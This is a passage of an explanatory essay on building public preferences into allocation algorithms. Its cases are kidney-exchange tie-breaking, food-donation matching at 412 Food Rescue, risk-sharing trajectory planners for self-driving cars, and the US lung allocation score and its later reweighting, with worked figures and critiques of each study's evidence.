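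Some people changed steadily in one direction, which noise does not explain. In the larger study, the people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought, starting with every feature on the screen and gradually settling on those that mattered to them, a process psychologists call preference construction. In that case a single round takes place before people have settled their views, and a system should give them practice questions and give later answers more weight. But they may also have become tired or bored after hundreds of similar choices, in which case the early answers would be better. The records of their choices fit both explanations. The drift was modest, with a correlation of only −0.12 between the time separating two sessions and how well the models for those sessions agreed.

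The interviews provide the best evidence that people sometimes change their minds for a reason. Four of the 20 participants revised an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then noticed that it could be a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. The interviewer's questions may have prompted some of these changes, which would probably be rarer on a website that only records clicks. When someone changes their mind for a reason, a system should discard the old answer rather than average it with the new one. If someone gives dependants a weight of 8 on Monday and, after thinking about it, 0 on Friday, the average is 4, a weight the person never held. But if the change was noise, 4 may be the best estimate. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell these cases apart by looking at choices alone, and also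 need to ask people for their reasons.

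## Tests on simulated and past decisions: kidneys, food donations and driving risk

Changes in people's answers are a practical problem only if they change how a system treats someone. Researchers can check this by running a program on simulated people or old records to see who gains and who loses.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, so that each patient receives a kidney from the other patient's donor. Three or four pairs can also trade in a ring. Exchanges avoid longer rings because surgeons have to do all the operations at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

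Each pair can join only one ring, and a program looks for the set of rings that gives kidneys to the most patients. Often several sets tie. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two patients get kidneys either way, and an ordinary program picks one arbitrarily. Many exchanges also give some transplants extra weight, and in the United States a committee sets these weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried using the public's judgments to break the ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

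They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four facts about a patient that should affect who gets a kidney and four that should not. Age came first, with 80 people saying it should count and 10 saying it should not, though the instructions had used it as an example. Aspects of health that people can control, such as diet and drug use, got 53 mentions in favour, and other aspects, such as cancer, got 44. Having dependants got only 18, so the researchers kept the first three. They warned that people had listed only what came to mind. Nine said that a criminal record should count, but perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly.

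Next, 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
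| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, written here with a positive score p for each patient:

P(i over j) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

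The most popular patient has a score of 1 by convention, so the model predicts that 81 per cent of people, or 1/(1 + 0.236), would choose this patient over the second.

The adapted program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, without using the scores. Among the plans that help this many, it then picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. So it never chooses a two-way trade over a three-way one, however high the scores of the patients in the smaller trade.

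Freedman and colleagues tested the program on a simulated exchange, modelled where possible on the American one. Each day some pairs joined, others left, and the program matched the pairs it could. Half of the planned transplants then fell through, as many do in reality. Over five simulated years, both the ordinary and the adapted program matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Under the adapted program, 30-year-olds gained, except those who both drank heavily and had had cancer. Patients aged 70 who drank heavily, had had cancer, or both lost out most clearly.

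Nearly all of this change affected pairs whose blood types already gave them the worst chances of a match, such as those with a type O patient, who can accept only a type O kidney. Other pairs usually found a match under either program.

### Popularity and worth

To see whether the exact scores mattered, Freedman and colleagues replaced them with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993. This kept the order of the patients but made the gaps between scores tiny and equal. The program matched each kind of patient about as often as before.

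When the choice is between one patient and another, as in the blood-type example, only which of them ranks higher can matter. The size of the scores can matter when two plans differ by more than one patient. Suppose one plan helps the most and least popular patients, and the other helps those ranked second and third. The original scores favour the first plan by 1.003 to 0.339, but the evenly spaced scores favour the second by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were apparently too rare in the simulation to make much difference.

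Errors from noisy answers therefore do little harm if they leave the order of patients intact. But they can reverse the order of two patients with similar scores, and the program would then consistently favour the wrong one.

It is also fortunate that the sizes of the scores matter so little, because they measure popularity rather than worth. As Noothigattu and colleagues warned, a patient whom 90 per cent of people prefer is not worth nine times as much as the other patient. Freedman and colleagues made the same point about their own results, in which the top score is more than four times the second. A program that added up the scores without first maximising the number of transplants would save one 30-year-old light drinker rather than four others who had had skin cancer, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1. Freedman and colleagues never asked anyone to compare one patient with four, which is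 why they used the scores only to break ties.

A single set of scores also hides disagreement, since some participants preferred the heavy drinker to the most popular patient. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same answers to estimate how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary between people, and modelled this variation with a bell curve. Whenever a patient-donor pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from the curve and uses it to rank the possible recipients of the donor's kidney. The rankings therefore usually reflect the most common views, but sometimes reflect unusual ones.

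Freedman measured success by the recipient's place in the randomly drawn ranking, from 1 for the best to 8 for the worst. The typical average place was 3.24 with the new method, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three methods again matched about 62 per cent of patients. The new method was almost bound to do best, because the test used the same random rankings that the program was trying to satisfy. Unpopular patients got kidneys more often than under the single set of scores, though less often than with no priorities, which is a more informative result. Under the new method, two identical patients can fare differently because of a random draw, but the ordinary program also breaks ties arbitrarily.

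Everyone in these surveys was an online worker with no stake in the result. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real kidney exchange. They wanted patients, donors and doctors to help set any weights an exchange used.

### Food donations and the people who handle them

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. Its staff choose an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. Staff often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sharing the food more evenly could mean longer drives, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved build a program to balance need against distance, which they describe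 in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers took part, counting a couple who volunteered together as one. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in size, travel time, how recently and how often they had received food, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in their neighbourhoods. The researchers used the answers to fit a weighted sum of these factors for each participant, with the same bell-curve model as Noothigattu and colleagues.

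Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each fact. Many then answered more questions so that the researchers could refit their first model. The participants were shown the fitted model and their own rule, without being told which was which, along with the cases where the two disagreed. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 per cent of answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 per cent.

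Writing a rule and comparing particular organisations sometimes brought out different values in the same person. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured organisations in poor areas, but when she compared particular organisations, she thought about day-to-day operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons as closer to what mattered in practice. The director of a food pantry preferred his own rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that a policy should come from principles, not from reactions to individual cases. A charity could therefore end up with a different policy depending on which exercise it used, even if it consulted the same people.

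When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every organisation that could take it, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. Almost all participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Three staff members shared the 46 per cent, so each had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organisation.

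The people who ate the donated food did not get a vote. Lee and colleagues explained that these people knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff from the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely later.

### Replaying five months of donations

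Lee and colleagues ran the finished program on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with what the charity's staff had done. The Gini index in this table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Staff | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
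| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had worried that distributing donations more equally would mean longer drives, but under the program the distribution was more equal and trips were slightly shorter. It is less clear that the voting caused these improvements. Choosing organisations at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, though it did not favour poorer areas as the program did. A simple formula written by one employee, based on distance, poverty and the date of the last donation, might have done as well as the 23 models, but Lee and colleagues did not test one. They allowed for opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepted, but had to assume that the organisation would accept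 the donation and that a volunteer would make the trip.

The interviews are better evidence for the value of taking part. Participants said the charity's willingness to include different groups made them trust it and the program more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about travel time, but learned that many cared as much about need. Almost everyone was glad that the program recommended twelve organisations and left the choice to a person. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never have details such as which organisation loves peaches and makes pies with them.

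Seeing other people's models did not always build trust. One volunteer was dismayed that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, and she trusted the charity less as a result, though she still considered the program fair. She also could not tell whether the other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had.

These participants had spent hours with the researchers, and one donor said he trusted the program partly because he had got to know them. An organisation that never took part would have less reason to trust it. Eight of the original participants missed the later sessions, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed. Lee and colleagues planned to put the program into use next, and UT Austin's *Current Projects* describes further work with an international food rescue organisation on using the method at a larger scale.

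### From crashes to small risks

A self-driving car distributes small chances of injury, which are harder to see than kidneys or food. For instance, giving a cyclist more room can put the car's passengers at more risk by bringing them closer to a truck. Awad and colleagues call the question of how to make millions of these choices the "statistical trolley problem". Their earlier example compares two programs that each kill 20 people. Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

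Equality might help to choose between A and B, but which one it favours depends on how many people travel each way. With as many cyclists as passengers, A is more equal, and its worse-off group has 15 deaths compared with 19 under B. With twice as many cyclists as passengers, the 19 cyclist deaths under B are equivalent to 9.5 in a group the size of the passengers. B is then more equal, and its worse-off group is safer than A's.

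### A formula for sharing risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program that steers a car. At each step, the program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would create for everyone nearby. It follows the path with the best score briefly, then plans again.

A person's risk, R, is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, H, taking the moment on the path when this product is highest. H runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the frequency of serious injuries in American crash records. It depends partly on how sharply the collision would change the person's speed:

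Δv = [m₂/(m₁ + m₂)] × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mass and speed of the person's own vehicle (or body), m₂ and v₂ are those of the other, and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is their relative speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist weighing 90 kilograms with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the cyclist's speed changes by 47 kilometres an hour and the car's by 3. The program ignores personal traits such as age and sex.

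The program rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. The cost of each remaining path combines comfort, travel time and this measure of risk:

J = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁C

The w's are weights, and the other letters stand for four ethical principles:

- B is the average risk of the n people involved, (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n. It represents the aim of reducing total risk.
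- E is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over all pairs. It represents equality.
- M is the greatest harm that a collision could do to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It represents concern for the worst-off.
- C is a discount for responsibility, (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ)/n. Someone who breaks a traffic rule has a higher r, which is always below 1, so the program gives less weight to that person's risk.

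(The published formula repeats B in place of C and does not divide C by n, but the discount works as Geisslinger and colleagues describe it only with both corrections.)

M does not account for how unlikely a collision is, so it would overwhelm the other terms if γ did not shrink it. With γ at 10, a harm of 0.5 counts as only 0.001, while a harm of 0.9 counts as 0.35. Choosing γ is therefore both a technical and a moral decision, because γ determines how much more a severe injury counts than a moderate one.

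Suppose the car can take one of two paths past a cyclist. On the first, the passenger's risk is 1 in a million and the cyclist's is 5 in a million. On the second, the risks are 4 and 3 in a million. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths and nobody has broken a rule, only B and E matter. With equal weights, they add up to 3 + 4 = 7 on the first path and 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 on the second. The program takes the second path because its sum is lower, even though the total risk is slightly higher, since that risk is shared more equally.

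Equal weights can also have a bad result. On a third path where both people have a risk of 5, the cost is 5 + 0 = 5. The program ranks this path above the first, although the cyclist is no safer and the passenger is in more danger. Whenever w₂ is more than half of w₁, raising the lowest risk in the group reduces the cost if nothing else changes. The lender in an earlier section had the same problem when strict equality led it to refuse loans without helping anyone.

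Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights when they tested the ethical program in 2,000 simulated traffic situations, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish program, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the ethical program than under the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the car were about the same. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under these two programs, but there were few crashes to compare. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

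### Disagreements about the formula

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) argues that some of the planner's principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other, according to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). The two paths past the cyclist show such a conflict, since one has the lower total risk and the other shares risk more equally. The weights settle the conflict, but nothing in the formula justifies choosing one set of weights over another.

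Equality and responsibility can conflict too. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) starts from equal risk but allows exceptions for strong moral reasons. For example, a car might take on more than an equal share of the risk because cars bring most of the danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly give every motor vehicle a small amount of responsibility, however well it behaves. But their formula also reduces the protection of a pedestrian who breaks a rule, and they admit that a program can't tell someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone who is fleeing an attacker.

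They wanted society to choose the weights and planned to study what road users prefer. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, later asked a representative sample of Germans to choose how a self-driving car should position itself in ordinary traffic, using interactive pictures. Participants did not simply minimise the chance of a collision, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit others. Their answers are more relevant to the formula than the Moral Machine's, because they concern risks rather than certain deaths. But people may be less generous when they choose a car for their own family, as with the earlier survey about buying self-driving cars.

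### Newer planners

In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the program learns by trial and error instead of scoring paths with fixed weights. It gets rewards for driving well and has to keep its expected ethical risk, which uses Geisslinger and colleagues' combination of collision probability and harm, below a limit. Training enforces the limit with the Lagrangian method that engineers use for fairness criteria, with risk in place of the gap between groups. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the program replays them more often than others during training.

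Li and Okhrin report that the program reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while still driving well in recorded traffic. Predicting where pedestrians and cyclists would go was easier in the test than it would be on a road, because the program used their actual recorded paths with some random error added. A real car would not have this information in advance.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger and colleagues calculate everyone's risk using only the information available to the car. A self-driving car may have data showing that it can safely pull in front of another car, but if it comes out of the other driver's blind spot, that driver does not know what it will do. The planner built by Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimates the risk of each collision twice, once from the car's point of view and once from the other road user's. The second estimate includes how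 uncertain that person probably is about the car's movements. A selfish version of the planner minimises the first estimate, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two.

They ran these versions in 683 simulated situations. Compared with the selfish version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. At one junction, the selfish version turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective one waited for it to pass. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective version did.

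The collective version merged into a narrow gap when nearby drivers could predict the car's movements well and waited for a wider one when they could not, so considering other people did not always slow the car down. Because no reliable method yet exists for estimating what other drivers expect, the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. The size of the benefit depends on those settings.

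### Reactions that the simulations leave out

In the tests by Geisslinger and colleagues and by Tolksdorf and colleagues, other road users follow the same paths whatever the car does. A real driver might brake when a car cuts in, so a simulation can record a crash that wouldn't happen on the road. It can also miss crashes that happen because people adapt. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will learn to step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. Their responsibility term is partly meant to discourage this, but their tests can't show whether it would, because the simulated pedestrians don't learn.

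The driving tests also measure the programs' performance mostly with the same risk estimates that the programs use to steer. If an estimate is wrong about cyclists at night, for example, the program will steer badly and the test won't show the error. Counting crashes is a more independent check, but Geisslinger and colleagues' simulation had too few crashes for a firm conclusion.

Kidney patients could react as well. If heavy drinkers knew that drinking would lower their priority, some would probably lie to their doctors about it, and others might not register at all. Each patient who stays away also takes a willing donor out of the exchange, so the number of transplants could fall even though the program still helps as many of the remaining patients as possible. In the simulation, the same kinds of pairs kept joining under every rule, so the share of patients who got a kidney stayed at about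 62 per cent.

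## Lung allocation in the United States, a working system with publicly informed weights

Freedman and colleagues tested their kidney-exchange program only on simulated patients. For lungs from deceased donors, the United States already uses a score that takes some account of an online exercise open to the public. Since 9 March 2023, the score has ranked everyone waiting for a lung, so there are records of who got a transplant and who died waiting. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for distributing donated organs, developed the score, mainly through its lung committee.

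### How the score ranks patients

Before 2023, OPTN sorted candidates into 36 classes and ranked them within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for OPTN's board, gives an example of the problem with these classes. A patient who had the donor's blood type and was 249 nautical miles away came ahead of one who had only a compatible type and was 251 nautical miles away, even if the second patient was much closer to death.

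Under the new system, each candidate has a composite allocation score of up to 100 points, and the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. When the system started, a candidate could earn up to 25 points for urgency, which depends on how long they would probably live without a transplant, and up to 25 for expected survival in the five years after one. Another 15 points were for patients whose blood type, antibodies or height make a suitable donor hard to find. Patients under 18 got 20 points, and people who had once donated an organ got 5. The last 10 were for placement efficiency, which mostly means being close to the donor hospital. The formula is a weighted sum of nine attributes:

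Score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉

Each R is the candidate's rating on one attribute, from 0 to 100, and each W is that attribute's weight. Urgency has a weight of 25 per cent, so a candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 18.902 points for it.

The weights alone don't show how much each attribute influences the ranking, because the committee also had to decide how facts about a patient turn into ratings. It rated expected survival after a transplant on a straight line, so every extra day counts the same. For urgency it chose a steep curve, because losing a day matters more to someone with four days left than to someone with a hundred. As a result, most patients get few urgency points. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) puts everyone with at least 2.5 urgency points in the most urgent group. A patient could therefore be in that group with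 a tenth of the available urgency points, while a 17-year-old got all 20 points for age.

### From comparisons to weights

OPTN collected opinions about the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1980. Participants see two considerations at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Miller and Alcorn explained that the committee wanted a method many people could use, and that other health care groups had used this one to involve patients in clinical decisions.

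Suppose a participant thinks that survival after a transplant is twice as important as urgency and six times as important as efficiency, and that urgency is four times as important as efficiency. In the matrix of these comparisons, each number is how many times as important the row's factor is as the column's, and the opposite comparison is its reciprocal.

| | Survival | Urgency | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
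|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Urgency | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.90, gives the weights. Saaty's own procedure uses the weights w that satisfy Aw = λw, where A is the matrix and λ is the largest number for which this is possible. With three considerations, both procedures give the same weights.

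The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent. If survival is twice as important as urgency, and urgency is four times as important as efficiency, then survival should be eight times as important as efficiency, but the participant answered six. The weights are a compromise that counts survival 6.6 times as much as efficiency. Perfectly consistent answers about n considerations give λ = n, and inconsistent ones give a higher value, so Saaty measured inconsistency with the index (λ − n)/(n − 1). Here λ is 3.009 and the index is 0.005. The index averages about 0.58 for random answers about three considerations, and Saaty's rule of thumb accepts values up to a tenth of that average.

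The check is important because contradictory answers can produce reasonable-looking weights. Someone who rates survival three times as important as urgency, urgency three times as important as efficiency, and efficiency three times as important as survival gets a weight of one third for each, the same as someone who rates all three equally important.

Disagreement between people can disappear in the same way. The usual way to combine answers is to take the geometric mean of everyone's ratings. If one person rates urgency five times as important as survival and another says the reverse, the result is 1, or equal importance. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reported that some patients and some hospital professionals gave extreme answers favouring urgency, while others in the same groups gave extreme answers favouring survival. The averages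 leaned only moderately either way.

The answers are also hard to interpret because the questions compare abstract goals, not particular patients. Someone who says that children's access is three times as important as efficiency could be thinking of a donor hospital 50 or 2,000 miles further away, and the right weight depends on which.

### Who took part in 2020

OPTN put the exercise on its website and promoted it at regional meetings, through professional societies and to patient groups. When it closed in autumn 2020, 196 people had taken part. Of these, 44 per cent worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were in the patient group, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives. The average participant spent eight minutes on 16 comparisons, or about half a minute on each. Fifteen of the comparisons covered every pair of the six main considerations, and the other was within efficiency.

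The groups disagreed about urgency, which only hospital professionals ranked first. People from organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, ranked priority for past organ donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. People from these organisations also gave efficiency more weight than any other group did. All the groups ranked priority for children in the top half of their lists.

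The old score gave urgency 67 per cent of the weight and survival after a transplant 33 per cent. Every group wanted survival to count for more. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the old split, giving urgency 56 per cent and survival 44. The general public nearly reversed it, giving urgency 36 per cent and survival 64.

The public's figure comes from very few people. Hospital professionals and patients made up three quarters of the participants, and the remaining 50 or so were split among four groups, one of which was the general public. Some participants also seem to have found the question confusing. One commented that urgency and survival should not be alternatives, because what matters is how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one.

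Alcorn reminded the committee that "this is not a public opinion survey" and told members to read the written comments alongside the ratings. One person at a regional meeting had complained that the process got no input from "the true population of patients who are ill" and that its language was too hard for many patients.

### What past allocation implied

The committee also wanted to know what weights the old rules had implied. Its researchers used revealed-preference analysis, which infers priorities from past decisions. They looked for the weights that would make a points system most closely reproduce the old system's recorded rankings of candidates. Because the old system followed written rules, these weights describe the rules' effects, not what doctors or patients wanted.

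In this table, the public exercise gives equal weight to each of the six participant groups. The committee's answers come from the same kind of exercise.

| | Past practice | Public exercise | Committee's own answers | Weight adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 18% | 19% | 15% |
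| Past organ donor | not included | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Distance or efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(Alcorn's table prints 10 per cent for the committee's weight on biology, but the column then adds up to only 91. With 19 per cent it adds up to 100 and matches the 54–46 split between equity and utility that Alcorn reports for the committee.)

The 4 per cent weight for age in past practice favoured adults, because the analysis used lungs from adult donors, which went to adults first. The age weights in the other columns favour children.

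The 81 per cent for distance is partly a result of how the researchers measured it. They compared a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, further than lungs could realistically travel. A weight measures the difference between the two ends of a scale, so a longer scale produces a larger weight. With more realistic distances, the weight was far below 81 per cent, although distance still counted more than anything else. The contrast between 81 and 10 per cent therefore exaggerates how far the old rules were from what participants wanted, although those rules ranked nearby patients first.

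### How the committee chose the final weights

The committee then had several sets of weights simulated. The first round tested four sets. Two were close to the exercise's results, one gave efficiency 40 per cent, and one gave biology 40 per cent. The biology set was based on a claim in the briefing that participants had given biology about 40 per cent, but Alcorn's figure is 18 per cent, which reaches 40 only if the 22 per cent for children is added. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also calculated how much each goal could gain from a higher weight. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30 per cent would not help children further.

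In the second round, the committee fixed the weights for biology, children and past donors and varied the rest. Under the old rules, the simulation had 435 deaths on the waiting list and a median distance of 195 nautical miles between donor and recipient.

| Weight on efficiency | Deaths, urgency equal to survival | Deaths, urgency twice survival | Median distance, urgency equal to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
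| 10% | 260 | 231 | 353 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 | 283 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 | 236 |

The committee gave efficiency a weight of 10 per cent and weighted urgency and survival equally. In simulations, giving urgency twice the weight of survival prevented 29 more deaths on the waiting list than equal weights did. With equal weights, 23.4 per cent of recipients died within two years of a transplant, compared with 23.7 per cent when urgency counted double, a difference of about three in every thousand. The benefit of equal weights may be larger over five years, the period the new score uses.

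The exercise seems to have had the most influence on the decision to weight urgency and survival equally. In their own answers, committee members had given urgency nearly three times the weight of survival. They tested equal weights to see the effect of participants' preferences, and then adopted them. They also extended the survival measure from one year to five, partly because participants had written that one year was too short. But the committee made the final decision, and it had to consider federal law and the simulations as well as the answers.

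### The first year

Weiss and Hawkins compared the year before the new score with the year after. The transplant rate rose 16 per cent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person waiting for a year. The rate at which people died waiting or became too sick for a transplant fell 29 per cent, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* (2024), the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles.

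A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed that year. The score sets the order in which patients are offered lungs and doesn't determine how many people donate. If 16 per cent more lungs became available for the same number of patients, the transplant rate would rise by 16 per cent however patients were ranked. The simulation with the weights the committee adopted can help us judge which changes the score could explain.

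| | Simulated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant rate | −10% | +16% |
| Deaths on the waiting list | −40% | −29% |
| Median distance | +81% | +101% |

The simulated transplant rate fell because patients who could safely wait did so for longer, not because there were fewer transplants. The actual rise therefore more probably came from a larger supply of lungs or changes in medical practice than from the score. The fall in deaths is better evidence for the score because the simulation predicted it, but extra lungs would also have saved lives. The simulated and actual figures for deaths are only roughly comparable, since the first is a count and the second is a rate that includes people who became too sick for a transplant.

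The first-year figures covered too short a period to judge survival after a transplant. According to a 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, early studies have found no drop in short-term survival. The review also reports that the score seems to have improved access for women and short patients, but that patients with type O blood or many antibodies remain at a disadvantage.

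### Blood type O

As with kidneys, type O patients can receive only type O lungs, but they compete for them with patients of every other blood type. The old rules partly protected type O patients by offering a lung to nearby candidates with the donor's blood type before other compatible candidates. The new score replaced this protection with up to five points. The committee had relied on simulations that contained an error about blood type, and the points turned out to be too few. Within three months, type O patients were getting fewer transplants.

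On 27 September 2023 OPTN corrected the rating scale for blood type. The transplant rate for type O patients rose from 218 per 100 patient-years under the original version of the score to 263 after the correction, about the same as before 2023. A fall after one change followed by a rise after its correction is stronger evidence of the scale's effect than a single before-and-after comparison, although each period lasted less than six months.

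Because the system uses points, OPTN could correct one scale without redesigning the rest. The episode also shows a limit of consulting the public about weights. Participants had said how much biology should count, but they could not be expected to notice that a simulation handled blood types wrongly.

### Lungs offered out of order

Organ procurement organisations are supposed to offer each lung to candidates in the order of their scores, but they sometimes skip down the list, usually because they fear the lung will go to waste. This practice, called allocation out of sequence, had become more common by October 2025, when the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the rise to the new lung score. HRSA's representative told the lung committee that about 15 per cent of lungs had been allocated out of sequence in 2024, and that skipping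 had affected about 90 per cent of patients waiting for organs of all kinds.

HRSA's concern is reasonable, because the weights have no effect on a lung that bypasses the ranking. Its evidence was also better than a simple before-and-after comparison. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), HRSA said that organisations had followed the ranking less in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, than in the West, where it had changed little. But committee members pointed out that compliance had improved over the previous two months without any change to the score, and they wanted three to six more months of data.

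They also doubted that distance was the main cause. A hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so going through the first 20 patients on a list could take 11 hours, however close the hospitals are. A representative of the registry that ran the simulations warned that giving efficiency more weight might even increase skipping, because hospitals would try to make up for the access that short and type O patients had lost.

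The committee considered three ways of giving nearby patients more points. The one it disliked least raised the weight on efficiency to 15 per cent and made a sharper cut to the efficiency points of patients more than 400 nautical miles away. In simulations, it shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and reduced the number of hospitals among the first 25 places on a typical list from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Short patients, who already had the lowest transplant rates, might lose a little more.

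On 17 November 2025, all 12 members who voted chose to leave the score alone and monitor the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine picked the 15 per cent option and three abstained. Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 for 15 per cent as an emergency measure. OPTN (2025) noted in its summary of the meeting that skipping had already fallen almost to its level before the new score. The executive committee later described the vote as a response to a directive from HRSA (OPTN, 2026).

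OPTN made room for the five extra efficiency points by multiplying every other weight by 85/90. Urgency and survival fell from 25 to 23.6 points each, age from 20 to 18.9 and biology from 15 to 14.2. The new weights can change who gets a lung. Suppose that, under the old weights, a distant patient has 30 points before efficiency is counted and a nearby one has 22. The nearby patient gets all the efficiency points and the distant one gets a quarter of them. With the old weights, the distant patient ranks higher, by 32.5 to 32. With the new ones, the nearby patient ranks higher, by 35.8 to 32.1.

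### The objections and what has happened since

The new weights were in force by May 2026, when HRSA told hospitals in its *May 2026 update* (2026) to familiarise themselves with the change. OPTN collected public comments from 20 May to 3 July, after the weights had taken effect, whereas in 2020 the public could comment before the committee settled them.

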